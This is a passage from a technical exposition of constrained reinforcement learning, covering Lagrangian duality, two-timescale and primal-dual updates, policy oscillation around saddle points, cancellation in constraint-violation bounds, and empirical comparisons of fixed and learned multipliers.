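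Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, object to fixed weights for a different reason. They argue that training can stall at a poor compromise where the objectives' gradients cancel, even though it could reach a better policy by letting one objective get worse temporarily. Their method reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough.

With a KL penalty, a weighted sum is strictly concave in the response probabilities, so such a trap can come only from the network's limits or the training algorithm. On a dialogue dataset with equal preference for helpfulness and harmlessness, Tan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7.49 with a language-model judge, against 7.03 for the best of three earlier multi-objective methods. Those methods average the parameters of separately trained models, combine gradients, or put the desired rewards in the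 prompt. None of them simply maximises a fixed weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't show whether a weighted sum would have stalled.

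## What solving for the multiplier first gives

With a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues could compute the multiplier first and then train the language model once. In an ordinary CMDP, we can likewise minimise the dual function $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ first and then solve a single MDP with the resulting weights. The minimum of $D$ is the correct optimal value, but without a penalty the resulting policy can be badly wrong.

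### The right value without the policy

Szepesvári has an example with one state and two actions. The first action earns $-1$ on $r_0$ and 1 on $r_1$, and the second earns 0 on both. (These are the rewards of the cautious and direct responses in the language-model example, without the penalty.) If $x$ is the probability of the first action and the threshold is one half, the problem is to maximise $-x$ subject to $x \ge \tfrac12$. The solution is $x = \tfrac12$, with value $-\tfrac12$.

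The Lagrangian is

$$L = -x + \lambda\left(x - \tfrac12\right) = (\lambda - 1)\,x - \tfrac12\lambda .$$

For $\lambda$ below 1 the best $x$ is 0, and for $\lambda$ above 1 it is 1, so the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} -\tfrac12\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1, \\ \tfrac12\lambda - 1 & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

Its minimum is $-\tfrac12$, at $\lambda = 1$. That is exactly the value of the constrained problem, and 1 is the correct multiplier. But look at the policies on either side:

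| $\lambda$ | Best $x$ | $D(\lambda)$ | $V_0$ of the best policy | Margin $x - \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.495 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | −0.5 | anything from −1 to 0 | anything from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 1 | −0.495 | −1 | 0.5 |

An error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes the dual value by only 0.005, but the resulting policy either does nothing to satisfy the constraint or incurs twice the necessary cost. Using the exact multiplier, $\lambda = 1$, doesn't help, because every policy then has the same Lagrangian value.

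The slope of $D$ explains why. Wherever the best policy is unique, the slope equals that policy's margin. Here it jumps from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ without passing through 0, the margin of the policy we want. With one constraint, we can recover that policy by mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies just below and just above the optimal multiplier so that the average margin is zero. In this example, the mixture is half of each. This works because we use the constraint a second time to choose the proportions, a step that solving an MDP with fixed weights does not include.

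### When the two values agree

In a finite CMDP, the primal and dual values are equal whenever some policy is feasible, by linear-programming duality. Results for continuous states and actions usually also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every constraint by some margin. The one-state example satisfies this condition because $x = 1$ meets the threshold with a margin of one half.

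Slater's condition also keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. If we raise the threshold to 1, only $x = 1$ is feasible and no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, so the condition fails. The two values still agree, at $-1$, but now every $\lambda \ge 1$ minimises the dual function, so an algorithm's multiplier could grow forever and still be optimal.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the max-min and min-max values are equal for continuous states and actions if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Equality isn't guaranteed in general, because values are not concave in a policy's action probabilities. The proof uses $P(\xi)$, the best achievable $V_0$ when the thresholds rise by $\xi$. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two sets of thresholds gives a policy that meets the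 average of those thresholds and earns the average $V_0$. The best policy for the averaged thresholds does at least as well, so $P$ is concave. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem then gives equal values under Slater's condition.

In the one-state example, $P(\xi) = -(\tfrac12 + \xi)$ for $\xi$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Its slope is $-1$, so raising the threshold lowers the optimal $V_0$ by the same amount, as the multiplier of 1 indicates. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the best feasible one is $x = 1$, with $V_0 = -1$. $D$ stays the same, because the inner maximum is always attained at $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, so there is now a duality gap of $\tfrac12$. The equality therefore depends on allowing randomised policies, even though the inner problem can always be solved without one.

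The same paper considers policies represented by a neural network or other parameterised function. It calls a family of policies $\epsilon$-universal if, for every policy, some member of the family has action probabilities whose absolute differences from that policy's sum to at most $\epsilon$ in every state. Paternain and colleagues prove that, even over an infinite run, the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If rewards never exceed $B$ in size, each value then changes by at most $B\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is $B$, a tenth of the largest possible value. A more flexible network makes $\epsilon$ smaller, and Paternain and colleagues conclude that the loss in optimality can be made arbitrarily small.

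They also conclude that one can solve the constrained problem "exactly in the dual domain", and that existing primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. That goes too far if "solve" means finding a policy. Two years later, the same four researchers pointed out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that an optimal policy can't always be recovered from optimal multipliers, even when there is no duality gap.

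Their example is an agent that monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with a third region, $R_0$, between them. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from there it can stay or return to $R_0$. It has to maximize its time in $R_0$ while spending at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives each region a third of the time, which is optimal. A deterministic policy always leaves $R_0$ in the same direction, so in the long run it never visits the other region and breaks a constraint. The optimal multipliers are both 1. With those weights the agent earns 1 per step wherever it is, so all policies tie, including one that never leaves $R_1$.

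Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do prove something positive about the dual approach. Suppose the agent solves the MDP for the current multipliers, follows that policy for a while, and then raises the multiplier of any constraint it fell short of and lowers the others. If it keeps doing this forever, its long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one. Its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size for the multipliers and $B$ bounds the distance between each constraint reward and its threshold. (The theorem assumes Slater's condition and unbiased estimates of the constraint values.)

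With $\eta = 0.1$ in the one-state example, a multiplier of 0.98 gives $x = 0$, which misses the threshold by one half and raises the multiplier to 1.03. That gives $x = 1$, which lowers the multiplier back to 0.98. The average of $x$ is the required one half, but each individual policy has $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, so no iteration is a good place to stop.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input along with the state, and they keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. This suits a patrolling robot with a requirement on its long-run average. It is less attractive for a system that will act only a few times, since it might violate the requirement every time.

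### Which variable should move slowly

Most algorithms don't solve a whole MDP between multiplier updates. They take small steps in both variables,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - b_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda},$$

keeping $x$ between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ at or above 0. In the one-state example the two derivatives are $\lambda - 1$ and $x - \tfrac12$. A two-timescale method makes one sequence of step sizes shrink faster than the other, so that the ratio goes to zero. If the policy is slow, the multiplier has time to respond almost fully before the policy has moved much. If the multiplier is slow, the policy has time to become almost optimal for the current multiplier, and the method approximately minimises the dual function.

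Szepesvári simulated both versions on the one-state example. With steps of $1/k$ for the policy and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the multiplier, the policy converged to one half. When he swapped the step sizes, the multiplier converged but the policy kept swinging between 0 and 1. In each run, only the slow variable reached its optimal value. Since the policy is what the user wants, he argues that it should be the slow variable, and says that the opposite choice "just cannot work".

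To see why the slow variable has the advantage, consider what each one is optimising. A slow multiplier goes downhill on $D$, which has a single lowest point at $\lambda = 1$. A slow policy goes uphill on $\Phi(x) = \min_\lambda L(x,\lambda)$. If we cap the multiplier at 2 to keep this finite, then

$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} x - 1 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\ -x & \text{if } x \ge \tfrac12, \end{cases}$$

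which has a single highest point at $x = \tfrac12$. The fast variable only has to be a best response to the slow one. Once the slow variable has arrived, everything is a best response, so nothing holds the fast variable in place.

Papers nevertheless usually updated the multiplier more slowly than the policy. Szepesvári lists Borkar's 2005 actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs, a 2003 paper by Krishnamurthy, Martin and Vázquez-Abad, and Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan's 2012 extension of Borkar's method to approximate value functions. A more recent example is *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor. In its convergence proof, the value estimates update fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest, so the policy updates can be analyzed as if the value estimates were already accurate and the multiplier were fixed.

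Szepesvári guesses that people chose this order because it simplifies the analysis and lets them reuse existing MDP algorithms unchanged. If the policy is updated slowly instead, the MDP algorithm has to take small gradient-like steps, and the analysis gets more complicated.

A slow multiplier can still work in some cases. *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) proves convergence for a method with fast value estimates and a slow dual variable. For each fixed value of the dual variable, the value estimates converge to a single point that depends on it. Existing theory then implies that both converge with probability one. An ordinary CMDP with a fast policy lacks this property at the critical value of the multiplier. In the one-state example, the best $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 as $\lambda$ passes 1, and at $\lambda = 1$ no single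 $x$ is best.

### Danskin's theorem and the missing proof

Szepesvári's justification for a slow policy rests on Danskin's theorem. Let $\lambda_*(x)$ be the multiplier's best response to $x$, so that $\Phi(x) = L(x,\lambda_*(x))$. By the chain rule,

$$\Phi'(x) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda}\,\lambda_*'(x).$$

If $\lambda_*(x)$ is positive, finite and differentiable, then $\partial L/\partial\lambda$ is zero there, because $\lambda_*(x)$ minimises $L$ and is not at the edge of its range. The second term therefore vanishes, and following the gradient of $L$ with the multiplier held fixed at $\lambda_*(x)$ still takes the policy uphill on $\Phi$, even though the multiplier changes with the policy. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm computes this gradient.

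He warns that these conditions don't hold for a CMDP, and he uses the theorem only as motivation. The Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so the best response is infinite for a policy that misses a threshold and zero for one with room to spare. The conclusion still holds in the capped one-state example. Below $x = \tfrac12$, the best multiplier is 2 and the partial derivative is 1. Above it, they are 0 and $-1$. Both derivatives match the slope of $\Phi$. The remaining problems are the corner at one half, the noise in real gradient estimates, and a multiplier that is never quite at its best response.

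For the noisy case, he asked for step sizes whose sums are infinite, so that the variables can move any distance, and whose squares have finite sums, so that the noise averages out. Steps of $1/k$ for the policy and $1/k^{0.75}$ for the multiplier would satisfy both conditions. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ steps in his simulation violate the second condition, but this is harmless because the simulation has no noise. He had "not seen a complete analysis of this approach" and listed the proof as an open question. Even in his noiseless run, he found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying.

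In his notes he points to a partial answer. In 2019 Lin, Jin and Jordan derived finite-time convergence rates for a slow player with a difficult objective against a fast player with a well-behaved one, the arrangement he recommends. Their result covers such problems in general, and the limit is a local optimum, which may not be the best constrained policy.

Ding and colleagues object that two-timescale methods are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune, and that convergence in the limit permits arbitrarily slow progress, with oscillation and overshooting at any finite time. Their own algorithms update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed, and they prove an explicit convergence rate for the final policy. Equal speeds alone don't guarantee this rate, since plain simultaneous updates rotate around the saddle point.

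The plain method lacks curvature. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) states that a first-order primal-dual method requires the Lagrangian to curve in the right direction at the optimum. In the one-state example, $L$ is a straight line in $x$ and becomes flat at $\lambda = 1$. With the required curvature, the policy would have a single best response to each multiplier, and the main objection to a slow multiplier would disappear.

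### A dual method whose final policy is usable

Adding an entropy bonus is one way to give each multiplier exactly one best policy, as a KL penalty does. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the objective and then work on the dual problem. In the one-state example, $x(\lambda)$ has the same formula as in the language-model example, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$, so the best $x$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $\lambda = 1$. The dual function also becomes smooth. Lu and colleagues derive its gradient from Danskin's theorem, whose conditions hold for the dual function once the bonus makes the best policy unique.

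Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Improve the policy for the current combined reward, entropy bonus included, by taking $K$ natural policy gradient steps. Each step raises the probability of actions with higher estimated value.
2. Measure the margin of each constraint and move its multiplier in the opposite direction. The faster versions also shrink the multipliers slightly at each update, which amounts to a quadratic penalty of strength $\mu$ on their size.
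3. After the last update, fix the multipliers, solve the MDP with the entropy bonus once more, and return that policy.

Step 3 is the procedure people follow under the scalarization fallacy, but it is legitimate here because the bonus has removed the ties. The theory requires Slater's condition, which bounds the multipliers from above. It doesn't require the coverage assumption of earlier dual methods, that the process has a positive chance of starting in every state. Lu and colleagues credit Ying and colleagues with a 2022 dual method that also used entropy in this way, but its guarantee required coverage.

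Getting a good policy from the multiplier requires a very accurate dual value. Lu and colleagues show that if the dual value is within $\Delta$ of its minimum, the policy's constraint violation is at most of order $\sqrt{\Delta/\tau}$, and its loss of reward is at most of that order plus a term proportional to $\tau$. Take $\tau = 0.01$ in the one-state example. At $\lambda = 1.01$ the dual value is only 0.0012 above its minimum, yet $x$ is 0.73 instead of 0.5. The $\sqrt{\Delta/\tau}$ term grows as $\tau$ shrinks, but a larger bonus can reduce reward more, so they set $\tau$ proportional to $\epsilon$ to reach an error of $\epsilon$ in both reward and constraints.

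The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations they prove sufficient, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Version | Policy steps per multiplier update | Gradient evaluations | Extra work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on multipliers | about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| Penalty | about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| Penalty | 1 | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times |
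| Penalty and a good starting policy | 1 | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times |
| Penalty and a good starting policy | 3 | $1/\epsilon^{2.375}$ | 5 times |

The first two versions nearly solve an MDP between multiplier updates. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) had rejected that plan because it requires too much computation. With a single policy step between updates, the method becomes an ordinary primal-dual algorithm. The proof still works because each multiplier update is so small that the best policy hardly changes, and one step is enough for the current policy to stay close to it. Solving the first MDP accurately gives a good starting policy, which keeps the policy close throughout. For comparison, Lu and colleagues list a rate of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ for an earlier primal-dual method without coverage. That method also applies only to processes with a fixed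 number of steps.

Szepesvári's objection is compatible with this result. He was right that a slow multiplier leaves an unregularised policy swinging between extremes. Lu and colleagues keep the multiplier slow but regularise the inner problem, which introduces a small bias and requires the steps to shrink with $\tau$.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the method on a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions. The first arm earns 1 on the objective and nothing on the constraint reward, and the second does the reverse. The threshold is 0.7, so the best policy picks the second arm with probability 0.7. This is the earlier one-state example with a different threshold and a constant added to the objective. NPG-PD, a standard primal-dual method without the entropy bonus, oscillated over 1,000 iterations. The new method, with one policy step per update and $\tau = \mu = 0.01$, settled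 down, and they report that its optimality gap and constraint violation both went to zero.

The comparison shows that regularisation helps, but it is a very easy test of the single-step version. With only one state and the chosen step size, a single policy step gives the exact best policy for the current multiplier, so the policy does not lag behind the multiplier. "Zero" is also approximate, because the penalty on the multiplier makes the method stop where the second arm's probability is $0.7 - \mu\lambda$, which is about 0.69.

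Lu and colleagues also tested the method on two small simulated tasks, with 21 and 25 states, where the policy does have to keep up with a changing reward. They tuned every method by searching over a range of settings. Theirs converged without oscillating, and faster than five earlier methods that also aim for a usable final policy. But both tasks start in a state drawn uniformly at random, which satisfies the coverage assumption the new theory was designed to avoid. The tests therefore don't show whether dropping that assumption matters in practice. They leave large control tasks to future work.

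## Why policies cycle when policy and multiplier are trained together

NPG-PD oscillated even on a two-armed bandit, where there is almost nothing to learn, so the updates must cause the oscillation. The one-state example is simple enough to show how this happens.

### Rotation around the saddle point

In that example $L = -x + \lambda(x - \tfrac12)$, where $x$ is the probability of the action that satisfies the constraint. Minimising the dual function gave the right multiplier but no policy. Suppose instead that both variables take small steps at the same time. It helps to measure them from the saddle point, with $u = x - \tfrac12$ and $v = \lambda - 1$:

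$$L = -\left(u + \tfrac12\right) + (v+1)\,u = uv - \tfrac12.$$

The policy moves uphill and the multiplier moves downhill, so with step size $\eta$

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \eta v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - \eta u_k.$$

The step $(\eta v, -\eta u)$ is at right angles to $(u,v)$, the line from the saddle point to the current position. It therefore goes around the saddle point and never towards it. Squaring and adding gives

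$$u_{k+1}^2 + v_{k+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(u_k^2 + v_k^2),$$

because the cross terms $2\eta u_k v_k$ and $-2\eta u_k v_k$ cancel. Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ that is only half a percent, but over 100 steps the distance grows about 1.64 times.

Suppose the policy violates the constraint. The multiplier rises, and once it passes 1, $x$ starts to rise too. The multiplier keeps rising until $x$ reaches one half. At that point the policy is exactly right, but the multiplier is at its highest, so $x$ keeps rising. The constraint now has slack, so the multiplier falls, and the same thing happens in reverse.

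Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. With $\eta = 0.1$, a full rotation takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37 percent. With $\eta = 0.01$, it takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3 percent. Updating the variables alternately, with the multiplier's update using the new $x$, stops the growth but not the rotation. In that case $u^2 + v^2 + \eta uv$ stays constant, and the pair moves around a closed curve. Moskovitz and colleagues demonstrate the outward spiral on the function $xy$, which is this Lagrangian without the constant.

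The spiral cannot grow forever, because $x$ has to stay between 0 and 1. Starting from $x = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the spiral reaches the edge of that range after about three turns. From then on, $x$ swings all the way between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ swings between roughly 0.46 and 1.54.

Real algorithms rarely adjust a probability directly. In the plain scheme that *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* describes, each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times its estimated value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the one-state example this adds $\eta v$ to $z$, the log-odds of $x$. The probability now never quite reaches 0 or 1, but the cycling remains. To see this, take

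$$E = \log(1+e^z) - \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 v^2,$$

which is smallest at the saddle point. Its gradient is $(u, v)$, at right angles to the step. Since $E$ is strictly convex, a step at right angles to its gradient always increases it, so the pair never settles unless it starts at the saddle point.

### Why the average converges

The average policy behaves much better. Adding up the multiplier's updates over $K$ steps gives

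$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K u_k = \frac{v_1 - v_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

As long as the multiplier stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the average of $x$ goes to one half. For the cycle between 0.46 and 1.54, the average over 1,000 steps is within about 0.011 of the correct answer, although $x$ still swings between its extremes.

The general argument uses regret. The policy's regret is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned against the multipliers that came up and what the changing policy did earn, and the multipliers' regret is defined the same way with the signs reversed. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\varepsilon_\lambda$ be the average regrets over $K$ rounds, $\bar\lambda$ the average multipliers, and $\bar\pi$ a policy whose occupancy measure is the average of those met during training. Because $L$ is linear in the occupancy measure and in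 the multipliers,

$$\max_\pi L(\pi,\bar\lambda) - \min_\lambda L(\bar\pi,\lambda) \;\le\; \varepsilon_\pi + \varepsilon_\lambda,$$

where the multipliers stay within some bounded range. The left-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only at a saddle point. Gradient steps of a suitable size make both average regrets go to zero, so the averages approach a saddle point. The inequality puts no limit on how far any single policy may be from the optimum, including the one that happens to be in place when training stops.

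This would be harmless if one could use $\bar\pi$. With a table of states and actions, one can average the occupancy measures and read off the policy. But a neural network stores its policy in weights, and averaging weights doesn't average policies. Suppose a single parameter $z$ sets $x = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training has passed through $z = 6$ and $z = -2$. These two policies have $x = 0.998$ and $x = 0.119$, which average to 0.56, while the average parameter, $z = 2$, gives $x = 0.88$.

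Averaging parameters causes a worse problem in larger networks, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network with one input $s$ and two hidden units, $\max(0,s)$ and $\max(0,-s)$, can output their sum, $|s|$. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones sets both input weights to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every $s$. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore dismiss parameter averaging as ineffective for deep networks.

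Averaging the networks' action probabilities isn't exact either. The average occupancy measure weights each policy in a state by how often that policy visits it, so a policy that visits a state nine times as often as another should count nine times as much there.

The exact method is to store every policy from training, draw one at random at the start of each episode, and follow it to the end. *Truly No-Regret Learning* calls this a mixture policy. It can require a lot of storage. A thousand copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 14 terabytes. To store fewer, one can measure the policies' values and solve a small linear program for the best mixing weights, since with $n$ constraints some optimal mixture uses at most $n+1$ policies. This requires accurate measurements, though, and each episode still follows a single policy. In the cycle above, more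 than half of the stored policies have $x$ below 0.15 or above 0.85.

### The walking robot

Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same pattern with a neural network. Their walking robot swung between walking normally, which broke its height limit, and lying on the ground. These swings appeared within individual training runs, which often ended at one of the extremes. Training looked stable when the researchers averaged the learning curves over several random seeds.

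Averaging over seeds hides the swings because different runs are at different points in their cycles. Suppose $x$ follows a cosine wave between 0 and 1 in each of ten runs, each starting at a random point. Their average typically stays within about 0.11 of one half, even though each run spends half its time below 0.15 or above 0.85. A smooth average curve is therefore decent evidence about the mixture policy but very poor evidence about the network that somebody will deploy. Plotting the individual runs would reveal the difference and requires no extra training.

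### Violations that cancel

Theoretical guarantees can conceal the swings in a similar way. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that has to learn an unknown CMDP over $K$ episodes, using policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. There are two natural ways to add up its violations of constraint $i$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \left(\theta_i - V_i^{\pi_k}\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K \max\left(0,\; \theta_i - V_i^{\pi_k}\right).$$

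In the sum on the left, slack in one episode cancels a violation in another. If the policy in the one-state example alternates between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ for 1,000 episodes, that sum is exactly zero, while the sum on the right is 250. Reward losses can cancel in the same way, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the constrained optimum. Here $x = 0$ earns one half more than the optimum and $x = 1$ earns one half less, so the total loss of reward is also zero. The agent therefore gets a perfect score on both measures while violating the constraint in every second episode.

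Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. For two that solve a linear program before each episode, they bounded the sum of constraint violations without cancellation, and the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$. For a dual and a primal-dual algorithm, they could only bound the signed sum. They thought this reflected a weakness of the Lagrangian methods, not just a gap in their proof, and left a stronger guarantee as an open question. The result is awkward because linear programs require too much computation when there are many states, and most practical algorithms are Lagrangian.

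In 2023, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* traced the weakness to oscillation, which keeps individual policies from being even approximately feasible. It gave the first dual algorithm with a guarantee that excludes cancellation. However, *Truly No-Regret Learning*, by several of the same researchers, says that the algorithm was not as efficient as people want such methods to be.

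*Truly No-Regret Learning* then proved a guarantee for a primal-dual algorithm with damped updates. Its sum of violations without cancellation grows at most in proportion to $K^{0.93}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of episodes that violate a constraint by more than any fixed amount. An agent that doesn't yet know its environment cannot avoid every violation, because it may have to try an action to learn that the action is unsafe. But the bound is very weak in practice, because halving the guaranteed average violation takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times for a $\sqrt K$ bound.

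The simulations are more encouraging. They use a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Independently drawn rewards would hardly conflict, making the constraint easy to satisfy, so the researchers made the constraint reward high where the objective is low. The plain primal-dual method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, and raising its learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. The plain method looked better than the damped method only when positive and negative errors could cancel in the sums; otherwise it was worse. The damped method settled, but with hand-tuned settings, because the theorem's settings need very many episodes to show any benefit.

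*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* addresses the problem in a simpler setting, where the agent makes one choice in each situation and that choice doesn't affect the next situation. Earlier methods for this setting adjust the weight on the constraint according to accumulated past violations, so slack carries over from one round to the next. The paper's algorithm instead recalculates the weight each round from its current estimates. It sets the weight to zero if the estimated cost is within the budget, and otherwise to the smallest value that brings the cost down to the budget. If the cost jumps over the budget at some weight, the algorithm mixes the choices on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the budget.

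The paper tested this on two simulated control problems. In one, the agent picks one of six controllers for a small drone and must keep the average overshoot above its target height at or below 1.75 centimetres. In the other, the agent picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building each day. Counting only violations, the total for the paper's method was 6 to 9 times lower than for two methods that accumulate past violations. After an initial period, the constraint weight in those two methods varied about three times as widely, and their policies crossed the constraint limit about 4 times as often for the drone and 9 times as often for the building.

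Part of the improvement comes from a faster start rather than from removing the cycle. On the drone task, more than half of the older methods' violations happened in about the first 10,000 episodes, while their multiplier was still climbing from zero. The new algorithm settled within 1,000 episodes. However, it needs a known upper bound on the optimal multiplier, and the paper leaves problems with several constraints, and those where actions affect later states, to future work.

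### Learned and fixed multipliers in practice

If learning the multiplier causes cycles, it might be better to search for a good value and keep it fixed. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025, revised March 2026) compares the two approaches on eight simulated tasks, each with an upper limit on a cost. In four tasks a small robot has to navigate while avoiding certain areas or objects, and in the other four a walking or running robot has to move forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

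They trained policies with PPO at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each. They then chose a fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with multipliers learned by the plain gradient update and by PID control. The version of PID control they tested responds to the current violation as well as to the accumulated past ones. The study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

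The best fixed value varied a great deal between tasks and limits, and results at the same value varied widely between seeds. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, their average results work out as follows:

| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Best return among those within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Gradient updates | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID updates | 9 of 16 | 6 |

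In the remaining case, a navigation task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. The plain gradient update stayed within the limit more often than the others, which gives it some support. But they tried only one setting for PID control, and as they write the two rules, PID control adds up past violations with a coefficient 350 times smaller than the gradient update does. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the rule's form from the effect of its speed.

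The fixed multipliers often produced costs far above or below the limit. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, the average cost was 4.75, and on a running task with a limit of 400, it was 506. Spoor and colleagues write that training with the optimal fixed multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. This claim is the scalarization fallacy. Policies that jump from one extreme to the other near the critical weight would produce results like these, but so would noisy training or having only 25 multiplier values to choose from. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the cost gradient throughout training to match the size of the reward gradient, so a fixed multiplier wasn't quite a fixed weight. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

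The averages can also hide violations of the cost limit. For HalfCheetah, one of the running robots, the fixed multiplier had the best return at the limit of 400, with an average cost of 284. But the standard deviation across the ten runs was 428, so some runs must have gone over 400. Each figure is also an average over the last 5 percent of training, or 1.75 million steps, so a policy that was still oscillating could meet the limit on average even if its final version exceeded it.

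There is another sign that the learned multipliers did not reach the constrained optimum. A policy that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit can never reduce the best achievable return. Yet for Hopper, a one-legged robot, gradient updates earned 1,683 at a limit of 25 and again 1,683 at a limit of 400, with about 15 times the cost. For Ant, a four-legged one, the return fell from 3,387 to 2,727. (At the limit of 25, Ant's average cost was slightly too high, at 27.75, but that can't explain the drop.)

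Fixed weights that work become much harder to find when there are several constraints. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights per constraint, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the character only had to look at a marker 90 percent of the time, every weight produced a policy that satisfied the constraint, and many gave good navigation. When it also had to stay off lava 99 percent of the time, two of the 49 combinations produced good policies. With a third constraint, on running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

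Learned multipliers avoid that search, but with five constraints at once, the character learned to satisfy them all without learning to reach the goal. It did both only after Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes.

### A critic that lags behind the multiplier

Learning the multiplier also changes the reward during training, which causes a problem the one-state calculation leaves out. Most of these algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the value of the current policy. Suppose the policy has $V_0 = 10$ and $V_1 = -4$ in some state. A single critic for the combined reward should output 6 when $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda$ rises to 1.5, the correct output drops to 4, so the old estimate is immediately wrong even though the policy and environment have not changed.

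*Why Dedicated Critics* (2026) proves that this drift biases a single mixed critic, and that separate critics for the objective and each constraint avoid the bias. The correct outputs of separate critics, 10 and −4 here, don't depend on the multiplier, so the algorithm can combine them using the multiplier's latest value. In a realistic power-system simulation with several constraints, the version with separate critics satisfied the constraints, while the version with a mixed critic did not.

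A slow critic can also make cycling worse, because the policy responds to an out-of-date multiplier. In the one-state example with $\eta = 0.1$, if the policy uses the multiplier from one step earlier, the distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 100 steps, compared with 1.64 without the delay. Separate critics remove this extra growth but do not change the basic rotation.

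### When no policy satisfies the constraint

Everything so far assumes that the constraints are feasible. If they aren't, the multiplier has no value to circle around. Suppose a designer sets the threshold in the one-state example to 1.1 by mistake. Even $x = 1$ misses it by 0.1, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the multiplier rises by at least 0.01 at every step, and after 10,000 steps it is above 100. If the designer then corrects the threshold to one half, the slack at $x = 1$ lowers the multiplier by only 0.05 per step, so the policy stays at $x = 1$ for about another 2,000 steps.

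Roy and colleagues trained a neural network to control a character that was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this with a feasible requirement for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier grew without limit, the policy updates became larger and larger, the critic's error diverged, and performance collapsed. A feasible constraint can also start this process if the agent takes a long time to learn to satisfy it, because the multiplier has time to grow.

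Their remedy was to make the weights compete for a fixed total. Each constraint has a free parameter $z_k$, the objective has a constant $a_0$, and the weights are

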